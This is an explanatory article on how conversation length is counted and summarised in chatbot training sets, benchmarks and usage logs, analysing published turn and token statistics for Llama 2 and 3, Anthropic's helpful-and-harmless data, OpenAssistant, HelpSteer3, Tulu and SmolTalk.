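# Conversation length in chatbot training data, evaluations and real use

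## How conversation length is counted and summarised

Conversation length is the amount of back-and-forth between a person and a language model within one thread. Most threads consist of a question, an answer and perhaps a follow-up, but a few run to hundreds of exchanges. Developers train and test chat models mostly on short conversations, which raises the questions of how the models behave in the rare long ones and how unusual those are compared with the training data. Answering these questions requires comparing lengths across training sets, benchmarks and records of real use. This is difficult because researchers use the word "turn" for different things and often publish averages, which give little information about the longest conversations.

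### What the model receives

A chat model retains nothing between replies. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless". When a user sends a tenth message, the surrounding software sends the model the nine earlier messages, their replies and the new message as a single input. OpenAI can also store the history so that a developer's program only has to send the newest message, but it still bills for all the earlier text.

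A model therefore receives a long conversation as a long text. Its length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once, including the reply it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives this limit as 1 million tokens for the company's recent Claude models and 200,000 for the others. Documents, images, tool descriptions and the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) also count towards the limit, as does any reasoning the model writes before it answers.

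*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 69.5 tokens per user message and 214.5 per reply across a million conversations from the researchers' free chatbot website. At 284 tokens per exchange, a 200,000-token context window holds about 700 exchanges and a million-token window about 3,500. Longer replies and attachments quickly reduce those numbers. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a pasted 70-page report takes up as much room as about 100 of those exchanges.

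When a conversation outgrows the window, the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude writes the summary and the developer can keep the most recent turns word for word. Anthropic also uses compaction to keep the active text short, because the quality of replies falls as a conversation grows. OpenAI's version starts once the conversation passes a set number of tokens and produces an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so a person reading the record cannot see what the model still has of the earlier exchanges. UK AISI's *Compaction*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lists cruder methods, such as deleting tool results and past reasoning from the history or trimming the history to a fixed percentage.

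In the Claude app, compaction runs automatically for paying users who have code execution switched on. Anthropic tells them that conversations can continue "indefinitely in most cases", while the full history stays in storage. A log of such a conversation might show 2,000 exchanges, even though the model had only a summary and the most recent exchanges in its context window when it wrote its last reply. The logged count shows how long the conversation was for the user, but it can be a poor guide to how much of it the model had in context.

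### The stages of training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of a very large body of text. They then turn it into a chatbot through post-training, which *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) divides into steps. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce chosen example replies, token by token. The examples include single questions with answers and longer dialogues, which people or other models may have written.

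The next step uses preference data, which are pairs of replies to the same conversation with a judgment of which is better. The judge is often a rater, someone a company pays or recruits to write prompts and compare replies. Some developers use the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies, and then adjust the chatbot so its replies score higher. Others train the chatbot directly on the pairs. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, often follows.

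Conversation length matters differently at each stage. A fine-tuning example with one question teaches the model how to answer an opening message, but only an example with at least thirty questions includes a thirtieth answer. In preference data, each judgment is about a reply at one point in a conversation, so the relevant length is the amount of conversation before that reply.

### Turns, messages and pairs

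A message is one contribution by the user or the assistant. A turn is a user message and the assistant's reply, so one turn is two messages. This is the clearest convention, but many papers do not follow it.

Suppose someone asks for a pancake recipe, gets one, then asks for a version without eggs and gets that too. The dialogue has four messages, or two turns if a turn is a user message and its reply. Djuhera and colleagues would count it among "4-turn conversations", which they describe as having a single follow-up. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, study how people react to answers, so they count each assistant reply together with the user message that follows it. The pancake dialogue contains one such pair. A conversation that ends after the first answer contains none and is left out of their data. They report a median of two for WildChat, a public collection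 of ChatGPT conversations, which means two replies that the user responded to, among people who responded at least once.

Two papers can also report the same number of turns for a dataset but count turns differently. Zheng and colleagues report a mean of 2.0 turns for LMSYS-Chat-1M, and *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 2. *ThoughtTrace* numbers each message separately, with the user at odd positions and the assistant at even ones, so its median is one exchange, made up of a question and an answer. The mean of 2.0 must be two whole exchanges, because the table that gives this figure lists another dataset at 1.2, and even the shortest conversation has two messages.

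The unit can change even within a single paper. The main text of *Fixing It in Post* describes a large part of SmolTalk, an open training set, as consisting of "3-turn samples". In the appendix, the most common length in SmolTalk is six turns, at 39.8% of the examples, which is exactly that part's share of the dataset. The main text is therefore counting exchanges, and the appendix is counting messages. The appendix gives a further 28% of the examples a length of three. Complete exchanges alone would give an even number of messages, so these examples most likely contain a system prompt, a question and an answer. If so, many of the examples that Djuhera and colleagues class as multi-turn contain only one user message.

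Token counts avoid the ambiguity about turns, but they depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Zheng and colleagues used the Llama 2 tokenizer and Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o's, and the two split the same sentence differently. Tokens and turns also measure different things. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compared real customer-service chats with chats in which a language model played the customer. Real users wrote a median of 19 words, and simulated users wrote a median of 111. One conversation could therefore contain several times as much user text as another with the same number of turns.

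### Where a conversation ends

A conversation is everything under one thread in a product or dataset. A session is a stretch of continuous use, which may cover part of one conversation or several conversations. Someone may return to one thread every evening for a month, or open five threads in an hour. OpenAI tells developers that they can keep using one stored conversation "across sessions, devices, or jobs".

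Memory features make it even harder to tell where one conversation ends and the next begins. Several chat products carry notes or passages from earlier conversations into new ones, so a thread logged as one turn may start with material from months of earlier conversations. Counting by thread then understates how much earlier conversation affects the reply. It can also overstate this effect when a user keeps one thread for convenience but changes the subject every day.

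A study's design affects where one conversation ends and the next begins. Jin and colleagues asked 1,058 people to each do two tasks of their own choosing. Participants had ten minutes per task and a button for starting a new chat. They produced 2,155 conversations, or about one per task. The time limits kept any conversation from growing very long, whatever the participants' habits at home.

### Mean, median and the long end

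The mean length of a set of conversations is the total number of turns divided by the number of conversations. The median is the length of the middle conversation when all are ordered from shortest to longest. The two can differ widely. In an invented set of 1,000 conversations, where 600 have one turn, 300 have three, 90 have ten and 10 have a hundred, the mean is 3.4 turns and the median is 1.

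| Turns per conversation | Conversations | Share of conversations | Turns in total | Share of all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 60% | 600 | 18% |
| 3 | 300 | 30% | 900 | 26% |
| 10 | 90 | 9% | 900 | 26% |
| 100 | 10 | 1% | 1,000 | 29% |

The conversations contain 3,400 turns in all, with a mean of 3.4 and a median of 1. Neither number shows that 1% of the conversations contain 29% of the turns.

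Real data have the same lopsided shape. Biswas and Lin found that publicly shared conversations with Google's Gemini had a mean of 11.2 reply pairs and a median of 3; for ChatGPT the figures were 7.5 and 3. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), people questioned a language model about automatically generated plans, and the conversations had a mean of 4.3 messages and a median of 2, which is one question and its answer. A mean well above the median is a sign of a tail, a small number of very long conversations. ThoughtTrace, which has a ten-minute limit, shows no sign of a tail in these figures, with a mean of 7.9 messages and a median of 8.

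The gap between the mean and the median does not show how long the tail is. If 600 conversations in the invented example had one turn and the other 400 had seven, the mean would still be 3.4 and the median still 1, but no conversation would go past seven turns. The median alone can also mislead about which of two datasets has the longer conversations, and so about which is the more demanding test. In *Screen Before You Serve*, the real chats had a median of three user messages and the simulated ones a median of six. But no simulated chat went past eight user messages, and a quarter of them stopped at exactly eight, while about one in twenty real chats reached ten or more.

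The survival function, S(k), is a fuller description that gives the share of conversations reaching turn k. In the first invented example, S(1) is 100%, S(2) and S(3) are 40%, S(4) to S(10) are 10%, and S(11) to S(100) are 1%. Plotted as a curve, S(k) shows how fast conversations end and how long the longest ones run. The sum of S(k) over every k is the mean length. Conversations still under way when a dataset closes look shorter than they will end up being, which lowers the far end of the curve.

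The meaning of a survival curve depends on why the conversations end. *One Battle After Another* (2025) draws survival curves up to turn 50 for a set of language models, but its benchmark ends a dialogue when the model's failures use up the patience allotted to the user. These curves therefore measure how long the models last, whereas curves from usage logs reflect the habits of people, who mostly leave because they have what they came for or have something else to do.

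### Counting by turns

The turn-weighted share is the percentage of all turns, rather than of all conversations, that falls in a given range of conversation lengths. It is the most direct measure of how much of a model's work happens deep inside long conversations. If p(n) is the share of conversations with exactly n turns, the turn-weighted share for length n is n × p(n) divided by the mean length. The hundred-turn conversations in the example therefore contain 100 × 0.01 ÷ 3.4, or 29%, of all turns.

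Part of a long conversation is its ordinary beginning, however, and the first ten turns of a hundred-turn thread put the model in no unusual position. To isolate the late turns, count only those beyond some position k. A conversation with n turns has n − k of them if n is greater than k, and otherwise none. This gives:

share of turns beyond position k = (sum over all n > k of (n − k) × p(n)) ÷ mean length

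With k = 10, only the hundred-turn conversations contribute. They make up 1% of conversations and have 90 late turns each, so the sum is 0.9, and 0.9 ÷ 3.4 is 26%. About one in four of the model's replies therefore comes after the tenth turn, though a developer who looked only at the number of conversations would put the long ones at 1% of use.

### Sampling conversations, messages or users

Length statistics depend on whether a researcher samples conversations or messages. In the invented set of a thousand conversations, a randomly chosen conversation has a 1% chance of being a hundred turns long. A randomly chosen message has a 29% chance of coming from a hundred-turn conversation, because each of those conversations contains a hundred times as many messages as a one-turn conversation. The average length of the conversation containing a randomly chosen message is 33 turns, nearly ten times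 the mean across conversations.

Published studies do not always distinguish between shares of messages and shares of conversations. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted messages by topic but reported that three topics make up nearly 80% of "all conversations". OpenAI's announcement of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations. A topic that tends to produce long threads will make up a larger share of messages than of conversations.

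Sampling users changes the result again, and the direction of the change depends on who has the long conversations. Suppose the thousand conversations came from 100 people with ten each. If the ten longest belong to ten different people, 10% of users have had a hundred-turn conversation, but if all ten belong to one person, only 1% have. The table above is identical in both cases, so only data on users can show how many people long conversations affect.

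Such data are scarce in public datasets, which mostly identify people by internet address, if at all. The 210,479 "users" of LMSYS-Chat-1M are addresses of visitors to a site that required no registration. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, tracked WildChat users by their scrambled addresses. To exclude probable shared networks, it dropped addresses that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, and any with more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 addresses and their 677,000 conversations, an average of 218 per address. The conversation limit is a sensible way to exclude a university network, but it would also exclude a single very heavy user.

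## Llama 2 and Llama 3: conversations written by paid raters

Meta described its paid raters' work in detail in two reports on its Llama models, whose trained weights anyone can download. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) covers the first chat version, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers its successor. Both reports give the mean number of turns in the raters' dialogues.

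No leading developer appears to have published a comparable breakdown since. The closest later account, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), also comes from Meta and describes how raters and real users supplied data for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Disclosure has also declined in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on 100 indicators and found that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with Meta down 29 points. The indicators changed between the two years, which may explain part of the drop, but training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The Llama figures are therefore hard to replace, although they describe chat data from 2023 and 2024, before long tool-using transcripts became a large part of training.

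### From a rater's message to a training example

For Llama 2, Meta first had people write both the questions and the answers. It stopped at 27,540 examples because the model's own answers were by then often as good as the human ones. It then had the raters compare replies instead.

A Llama 3 rater began by writing a message, and two different versions of the model replied. The rater chose the better reply and graded it significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. The rater could then improve the chosen reply by editing it or by giving the model feedback and letting it try again. After that, the rater wrote the next message, and two models replied again.

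For dialogues with tools, Meta says that the reply the rater chose or edited stayed in the conversation. It doesn't specify which reply stayed in ordinary chats. If they worked the same way, their histories contain the better of two replies at every step, sometimes with a human correction. These histories would then have fewer errors than those in real use, where a user usually gets one reply and any mistake in it stays in the conversation. When Nie and colleagues compared two versions of a model, they continued each conversation with one of the two replies at random, regardless of which one the rater preferred, so that the history would not favour either version.

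Meta then split each dialogue into one example per turn. A four-turn dialogue becomes four examples. The first contains only the opening message and the replies to it, and the fourth contains the three earlier exchanges, the fourth message and the replies to that message. Nobody graded whole dialogues, for instance on whether they solved the rater's problem. Raters came closer to this in one part of the data, where they wrote their own system prompts and assessed whether the models kept following them over the course of a conversation.

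Splitting a dialogue produces exactly one example with no history, the opening turn. Dialogues averaged 3.8 turns, so about 26% of the examples (1 ÷ 3.8) were openings. The share used in training may have been different, because Meta trained only on pairs in which the rater had called the chosen reply "better" or "significantly better".

Meta trained a reward model on the pairs and also trained the chatbot directly on the most recent ones. It reused the raters' messages in supervised fine-tuning. For each message, the newest model typically generated 10 to 30 replies, and the reward model picked the best one as the training example. The length of the raters' dialogues therefore affected both preference training and supervised fine-tuning.

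### Turns and tokens in the Llama 3 data

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives these averages for the two kinds of data:

| Data | Share of the set | Mean turns | Mean tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preference data** | | | |
| General English | 82.0% | 4.1 | 1,000 |
| Coding | 6.9% | 3.2 | 1,621 |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 1.8 | 1,299 |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 1.6 | 708 |
| All | 100% | 3.8 | 1,042 |
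| **Fine-tuning data** | | | |
| General English | 52.7% | 6.3 | 974 |
| Code | 14.9% | 2.7 | 753 |
| Multilingual | 3.0% | 2.7 | 521 |
| Exam-like | 8.1% | 2.3 | 298 |
| Reasoning and tools | 21.2% | 3.1 | 662 |
| Long context | 0.11% | 6.7 | 38,136 |
| All | 100% | 4.7 | 846 |

Llama 3 has a context window of 128,000 tokens, and the average preference example fills less than 1% of it. Dialogues are shortest in the reasoning and tools category, averaging 1.6 turns. Raters in that category started with single questions and moved on to dialogues and multi-step tasks only as the model improved.

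The fine-tuning mean of 4.7 and the preference mean of 3.8 may be in different units. Meta describes a fine-tuning example as a context, which contains all turns except the last, plus a final reply. The last turn must therefore be the reply alone, so each message counts as a turn and 4.7 turns is a little over two exchanges. The preference table must count whole exchanges, because two of its means are below 2 and a dialogue with a reply has at least two messages. No mean in the fine-tuning table is below 2.3. The token counts also suggest that the fine-tuning table counts messages, since the average context has 536 tokens, which is little room for nearly four earlier exchanges when the final replies average 310. If this reading is right, the fine-tuning dialogues are shorter than the preference dialogues, even though their reported mean is higher.

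The long-context examples are long because they contain long documents. They average 6.7 turns, compared with 6.3 for the general English examples, but have about 39 times as many tokens. Nearly all of those tokens come before the final reply. The long-context examples make up 0.11% of the fine-tuning examples but about 5% of the tokens. They train the model to answer a few questions about a very long text, which is a different task from replying late in a long conversation.

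### Llama 2's weekly batches

Touvron and colleagues collected Llama 2's preference data in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as Meta added more raters and they became faster. The 1.4 million comparisons came from dialogues averaging 3.9 turns. In Meta's summary of open preference datasets, the highest average is 3.0 turns, for Anthropic's helpful and harmless data.

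The Llama 2 team says it collected more multi-turn samples over time to make the data more complex, and that the examples became longer as a result. The batch figures only partly support this. The mean fell from 4.4 turns in the first batch to 3.6 in the eighth and ninth, then rose over the final five weeks to 4.3, still slightly below where it started.

Tokens per example nearly doubled, from 547 to 1,008, even though the mean number of turns ended slightly lower than it began. Most of the growth came from longer replies, which went from an average of 159 tokens to 259. A message and its reply together grew by 57% between the first batch and the last.

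### How many dialogues could have been long

Because Meta published only means, the number of long dialogues in its data is unknown. An assumption about the shape of the distribution gives a rough idea. Suppose that a dialogue has the same chance of ending after every turn. Lengths then follow a geometric distribution, and a mean of 3.8 implies a 26% chance of ending after each turn. To reach turn k, a dialogue has to continue k − 1 times:

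S(k) = (1 − 1/3.8)^(k − 1)

On this assumption, 6% of dialogues reach turn 10, 0.3% reach turn 20 and about 3 in ten million reach turn 50. Llama 2's comparisons, at 3.9 per dialogue, came from roughly 364,000 dialogues. If the lengths of those dialogues also followed a geometric distribution, about 1,300 would reach turn 20 and probably none would reach turn 50.

The true distribution could have fewer long dialogues than the geometric one, or more. If raters were told to stop after ten turns, no dialogue would reach turn 20. If 1% of dialogues ran to fifty turns and the rest averaged 3.3, the mean would still be 3.8, but about 30,000 times as many dialogues would reach turn 50 as in the geometric case.

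The published token counts help to narrow this down. A dialogue of n turns produces examples with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n turns of text, or n(n + 1)/2 turns in total. With p(n) again as the share of dialogues that have exactly n turns, the average over all examples is:

turns of text per example = (sum over all n of n(n + 1)/2 × p(n)) ÷ mean length

Long dialogues count heavily in this sum, so a long tail would make the average example much longer. A message and one reply in the Llama 3 preference data have 328.5 tokens on average, which allows a prediction for each shape:

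| Assumed shape, all with a mean of 3.8 turns | Reach turn 20 | Reach turn 50 | Predicted tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 0.3% | 3 in ten million | about 1,250 |
| Geometric, but with a limit of ten turns | none | none | about 1,120 |
| 1% run to fifty turns, the rest geometric | 1.1% | 1% | about 2,050 |

The published figure is 1,042, below all three predictions. This makes a heavy tail unlikely and suggests that Meta's raters produced even fewer long dialogues than the geometric assumption implies, perhaps because of a limit. The check is rough because it treats all turns as equally long. It also fails for the small reasoning and tools category, where examples average 1.6 turns but contain about four turns' worth of text, probably because tool results add to the history. General English, which makes up 82% of the comparisons, shows the same pattern as the full set.

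### The cost of judging long conversations

Meta needed long examples to fine-tune Llama 3. When it used only short ones, the model lost much of the ability to handle long inputs that it had gained in earlier training. But Meta found it "largely impractical" to have people annotate long examples, because reading them is tedious and slow.

Earlier versions of Llama 3 wrote most of its long-context training examples. For question answering, Meta cut long documents into chunks of 8,000 tokens and had a model write questions and answers about randomly chosen chunks. In training, the whole document went into the context. For summaries, a model summarised each chunk and then summarised the summaries. For code, Meta removed an important file from a repository and had a model work out which other files depended on it and write the missing code. After trying different proportions, Meta settled on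 mixing in 0.1% of this long-context data, which gave the best balance between results on short-context and long-context tests.

Meta used only short examples in the preference stage for Llama 3. This did not harm long-context performance as long as the fine-tuned model was already good at long-context tasks. Meta suspected this was because preference training takes fewer steps than fine-tuning. The long-context benchmarks in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* are mostly questions about long texts and searches for sentences planted in them. The result therefore supports using short preference data for reading documents, but it is weak evidence about long dialogues, where the model also has to stay consistent with its own earlier replies.

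Based on Llama 3's averages, a rater reads about 600 tokens to compare two replies to an opening message. A rater who receives someone else's conversation at turn 50 has to read about 16,700 tokens, or 27 times as much, for a single comparison. A rater who held the conversation has already read the history, but still has to remember it or scroll back to notice that a reply contradicts something from turn 12. Long conversations also take more work to review. Meta's reviewers for Llama 2 approved an annotation only if it was consistent with the dialogue history, so they had to know that history too.

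*Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) reports the same problem in a smaller study. People compared tutoring dialogues, some of which ran to 60 turns. In a trial, people took much longer to choose between longer dialogues because they kept going back and forth in the text. The researchers cut every dialogue to five turns, and a batch of 30 pairs still took 45 to 60 minutes. They argued that a tutor's tone is usually set within the first few turns. That is reasonable for tone, but the cut also removes any fault that develops later.

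In the human tests of the finished Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, raters judged only the last reply of each conversation. Llama 3's multi-turn test conversations had between 2 and 11 turns. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged in the Llama 2 paper that it would be more interesting to have the models complete a task and rate the experience over several turns.

Meta had already used generated data to fix a problem with longer dialogues in Llama 2. Early versions stopped following standing instructions, such as to act as a particular public figure, after a few turns. In a test where people asked about a hobby or persona set in the first message, the model answered correctly every time at turn 2, 10% of the time at turn 4 and never at turn 6. Meta fixed this with a method called Ghost Attention. It attached the instruction to every user message and had the model generate a reply, then deleted the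 instruction from all messages but the first and trained the model to give the same reply. The new version answered correctly every time up to turn 20, where the test ended. This was a narrow test of memory, in conversations that all fitted into about 4,000 tokens, but it shows that a model trained on a million comparisons from rater dialogues could fail after a few turns. It also shows that developers who know about a specific failure can repair it without having people write longer dialogues.

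### Pay, instructions and invented purposes

Raters' conversations also depend on how the job is set up. The Llama reports describe how Meta selected and tested its raters but give no pay rates. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) describes paying students per task, with a $10 gift card for every 15 dialogues of 2 to 10 turns each. The rate was about 67 cents per dialogue regardless of length, so a student who always stopped at turn 2 earned five times as much per turn as one who always continued to turn 10. Payment per comparison would largely remove this incentive, though comparisons later in a conversation would still take longer.

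Instructions can also make conversations longer. Annotators for *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of question answering over document collections, received a first question and instructions to write six to nine turns or more. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) uses the number of turns as one measure of a conversation's quality, because later turns tend to be harder for the system, but warns that a long conversation can still be poor. The lengths in such datasets mostly reflect what the designers asked for, so a mean of eight turns from annotators told to write at least six is no evidence about how long people talk to chatbots.

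Tiredness probably shortens dialogues too, although Meta's figures do not isolate its effect. Judgments became harder as Llama 2 improved, because the two replies became more alike, and the share of pairs that raters marked as "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply. To help their raters stay focused, Nie and colleagues showed them only the character's description, the conversation so far and the latest replies.

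Raters also have to invent a reason to talk. Meta asked its Llama 2 raters for simple prompts at first and harder ones later, and for Llama 3 it raised the difficulty in areas where the model was weak, so the topics depended on training needs. Someone whose own program keeps crashing comes back with each new error message, and may return to the same thread the next day. A rater who made up the program has no error messages to paste in and no such reason to continue.

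Llama 2's raters wrote 31 tokens per message on average, less than half as many as visitors to the public chatbot site that Zheng and colleagues studied, although the replies were of similar length. A few visitors who pasted in long documents could account for much of the gap, but people with real tasks do paste in documents, and raters seldom need to.

Users in real conversations can have purposes that paid raters lack. Nie and colleagues drew on millions of user interactions and had raters judge the final replies in existing conversations, so the raters didn't have to write long conversations themselves. They balanced the sample by conversation depth, from welcome messages to sustained use, and kept at least 10% of it for first turns.

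Their reinforcement learning still optimised one reply at a time, given a fixed piece of conversation, which avoided having to simulate the rest of the dialogue. Nie and colleagues accounted for a reply's effect on later turns mainly through a separate model that predicted whether the user would write again within ten minutes, and they used its predictions to help select fine-tuning examples. This favours replies that keep a conversation going, but a user's decision to write back is weak evidence of how good the conversation will be thirty turns later.

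## Open preference and instruction datasets

Meta published only averages for its raters' dialogues, so outsiders can only estimate how many were long. Other developers have released their dialogues, which lets anyone count the turns. *ShareChat* (2025), a paper comparing several datasets, reports a median of one turn for two early instruction sets, Alpaca and Dolly, so at least half of the examples in each had no follow-up question. Many later datasets contain more turns, but the lengths mostly reflect how their makers built them.

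### Anthropic's helpful and harmless data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected one of the first open preference datasets. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models, saw two replies to each message, chose one and continued from it. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one.

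Later comparisons therefore follow unusual histories. By the fourth turn, a helpfulness dialogue contains three replies that a worker preferred, while a harmlessness dialogue contains three that a worker picked for being worse. Bai and colleagues chose the harmlessness design to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but they think this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advise others to let harmlessness conversations move in the better direction.

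Meta's Llama 2 paper reports a mean of 3.0 turns per dialogue for the dataset. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.3 turns per sample, as did Zheng and colleagues in 2023. The two means probably average over different things. Bai and colleagues list about 162,000 comparisons, while the table in *Chatbot Arena* lists 338,704 conversations, roughly twice as many. The table most likely counts each comparison as two conversations, one ending in the chosen reply and one in the rejected reply.

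Each of those texts would contain the dialogue only up to its own comparison. Anthropic's conversations typically had about four comparisons, and a four-turn conversation would produce texts of one, two, three and four turns. These average 2.5 turns, close to the 2.3 in the table.

Meta's 3.0 could then be the mean length of whole dialogues. This can be checked with the formula used above for Llama 3's token counts. If whole dialogues average 3.0 turns and the texts average 2.3, the average of n(n + 1)/2 is 6.9, and the standard deviation of dialogue length (the typical distance from the mean) is about 1.3 turns. Most dialogues would have two to four turns, which is plausible for a repetitive paid task. A geometric distribution with the same mean would have a standard deviation of 2.4 and many more long dialogues.

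A mean of 3.0 is still lower than "about four comparisons" would suggest. One possible reason is that Anthropic discarded comparisons in which the worker had only the weakest preference. If the last comparison in a dialogue was discarded, the dialogue would look shorter in the released data.

The messages are also short, averaging 19 tokens, and the replies average 79. An exchange is therefore about a third as long as one on the public chatbot site that Zheng and colleagues studied. Anthropic found that about 20 workers produced around 80% of its data, so the lengths partly reflect the habits of a small group.

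Bai and colleagues tested whether later turns were harder to judge. Their reward model was slightly more accurate on the opening turn than on later ones, where its accuracy was nearly constant. But the test dialogues came from the same collection, so the result covers only the first few turns.

### OpenAssistant's message trees

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,000 volunteers built conversations one message at a time. One volunteer might write an opening question, several others might each answer it as the assistant, and others might reply to those answers as the user. The messages form a tree, and each path from the opening question is a possible conversation.

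The organisers chose single-message tasks so that they would lose little work when volunteers left. As a result, the person writing the fifth message usually had no personal interest in the request that began the conversation. The guidelines encouraged variety in the user's replies, which could ask for clarification, raise a follow-up question or change direction. The conversations therefore contain follow-ups, but not from one person pursuing a goal throughout.

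The dataset contains less dialogue than its totals suggest. Of its 66,497 trees, 52,159 (78%) consist only of an opening question that nobody had answered yet. Writing opening questions was a popular task, and the organisers continued only a fixed number at a time, so the rest waited in a lottery. Another 10,968 trees are complete and contain 92,365 messages, an average of 8.4 per tree.

A tree with 8.4 messages in a single line would have about four exchanges. Branches make the individual conversations shorter. In an example from Kilcher and colleagues, a tree with 12 messages is only four messages deep, so its longest conversation has two exchanges. The organisers also set limits on depth and number of messages, and changed them during collection.

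OpenAssistant's mean number of turns depends on which paths one counts. Kilcher et al. define a thread as the path from the opening question to any message, so the 12-message tree contains 12 threads, many of them overlapping. Counting only paths that reach the end of a branch would give fewer, longer conversations. Zheng et al. and Chiang et al. both leave OpenAssistant's average blank in their tables.

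### HelpSteer3 and the use of real conversations

NVIDIA took the user turns in its HelpSteer3-Preference dataset from real conversations with ChatGPT. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 40,476 samples with a mean of 3.5 context turns and a standard deviation of 4.1. The context is everything before the reply that people judged.

The standard deviation of 4.1 implies a long tail. Every context includes the user's latest message, so none can be more than 2.5 turns below the mean, and some must be far above it. A dataset in which 73% of contexts had one turn and 27% had ten would have almost the same mean and standard deviation, but no contexts of three or four turns.

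The spread is also wider than that of a geometric distribution with the same mean, which would have a standard deviation of 3.0. If a context turn is a single message, the mean would be 2.25 exchanges and the standard deviation about 2.05, still above the 1.7 of a geometric distribution. The multilingual part has the widest spread, with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 5.1.

The same two figures also show, by Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, that at most 5.8% of the samples can reach 20 turns and at most 0.8%, or roughly 300, can reach 50. NVIDIA also excluded contexts of more than 2,000 words, so a 50-turn context could average at most 40 words per turn. This rules out most long conversations about code or documents.

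Wang and colleagues kept the users' messages but had other models write new replies to them, because they did not want to train on ChatGPT's replies. This can break the connection between a reply and the user's next message. For example, a user who wrote "the second option doesn't work" was responding to ChatGPT's second option, but the new reply may offer only one. Such mismatches can accumulate, so the longest contexts are probably the least coherent. The judges saw the new replies throughout each conversation but compared only the last ones.

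From HelpSteer2 to HelpSteer3, the mean number of turns grew by a quarter, from 2.8 to 3.5, while the mean context length nearly quadrupled, from 711 to 2,638 characters. Similarly, Llama 2's examples grew mainly through longer replies.

### Tulu, SmolTalk and the three-turn template

Djuhera and colleagues compared two large open fine-tuning datasets, Tulu from the Allen Institute for AI and SmolTalk from Hugging Face. Of the 911,782 Tulu samples in their analysis, 95.5% have a single question and answer, and 1.8% have one follow-up.

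Tulu has few multi-turn samples mostly because of its sources. About half of the samples come from collections for mathematics, reasoning and code, where a typical example is a problem with a solution. Only 0.5% of the mathematics samples have a follow-up, compared with 23% of those about editing text. Real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat make up 10.4% of the dataset. Even if every multi-turn sample in Tulu came from WildChat, more than half of the WildChat samples would still be single-turn.

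In SmolTalk, by contrast, 70% of samples are classed as multi-turn, but the 39.8% of samples with exactly six messages all come from one generation template. *SmolLM2* (2025), which introduced SmolTalk, describes using a large Llama model to generate a million conversations of three exchanges (six messages) each. Filters for quality, safety and duplicates removed more than half of these conversations but did not change the length of the rest.

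The method comes from *Magpie* (2024). Chat models learn from text in which special markers show where each message begins. If a program gives such a model only the marker that opens a user's message, the model writes a plausible question. The program then has the model answer it. To get a follow-up, the program supplies the first exchange, another opening marker, and an instruction that describes a user who is "following up with additional related questions". The model then writes the user's next message.

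The program repeats this step a fixed number of times. The original Magpie conversations had two exchanges and SmolTalk's have three. The simulated user cannot stop after one good answer or continue to a tenth question, so a conversation's length shows only how many times the program repeated the step.

If the 28% of samples with three messages contain only one question each, as seemed likely earlier, only about 42% of SmolTalk has a follow-up question. Nearly all of that group has exactly three exchanges. The mean is then about 1.8 exchanges, and a geometric distribution with the same mean has a very different shape:

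| Exchange reached | SmolTalk | Geometric distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 42% | 44% |
| 3 | about 40% | 20% |
| 4 | at most 2% | 9% |
| 5 | at most 2% | 4% |

SmolTalk has twice as many conversations that reach a third exchange as the geometric distribution would give, but far fewer that reach a fourth. It contains almost no fifth answers to train on, despite its reputation for rich dialogue.

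A template can also tie a conversation's length to its subject. *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (2025) describes a Chinese version of SmolTalk with five exchanges for everyday conversation, three for 11 types of task, such as those in the original template, and one for six other types, including summaries and translations. Only everyday conversations continue past the third exchange, so training on this dataset would give a model no examples of later answers about code or mathematics.

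Quality filters can further reduce the share of multi-turn conversations in a dataset. Djuhera and colleagues had a language model rate the user's side of each sample in Tulu, and it rated 65% of single-turn samples "excellent" but only 22% of multi-turn ones. Their first recipe for a combined dataset admitted only "excellent" samples, so it excluded more than three-quarters of Tulu's already scarce multi-turn dialogues. The original rating software processed only the first exchange, so they had to adapt it to cover whole conversations.

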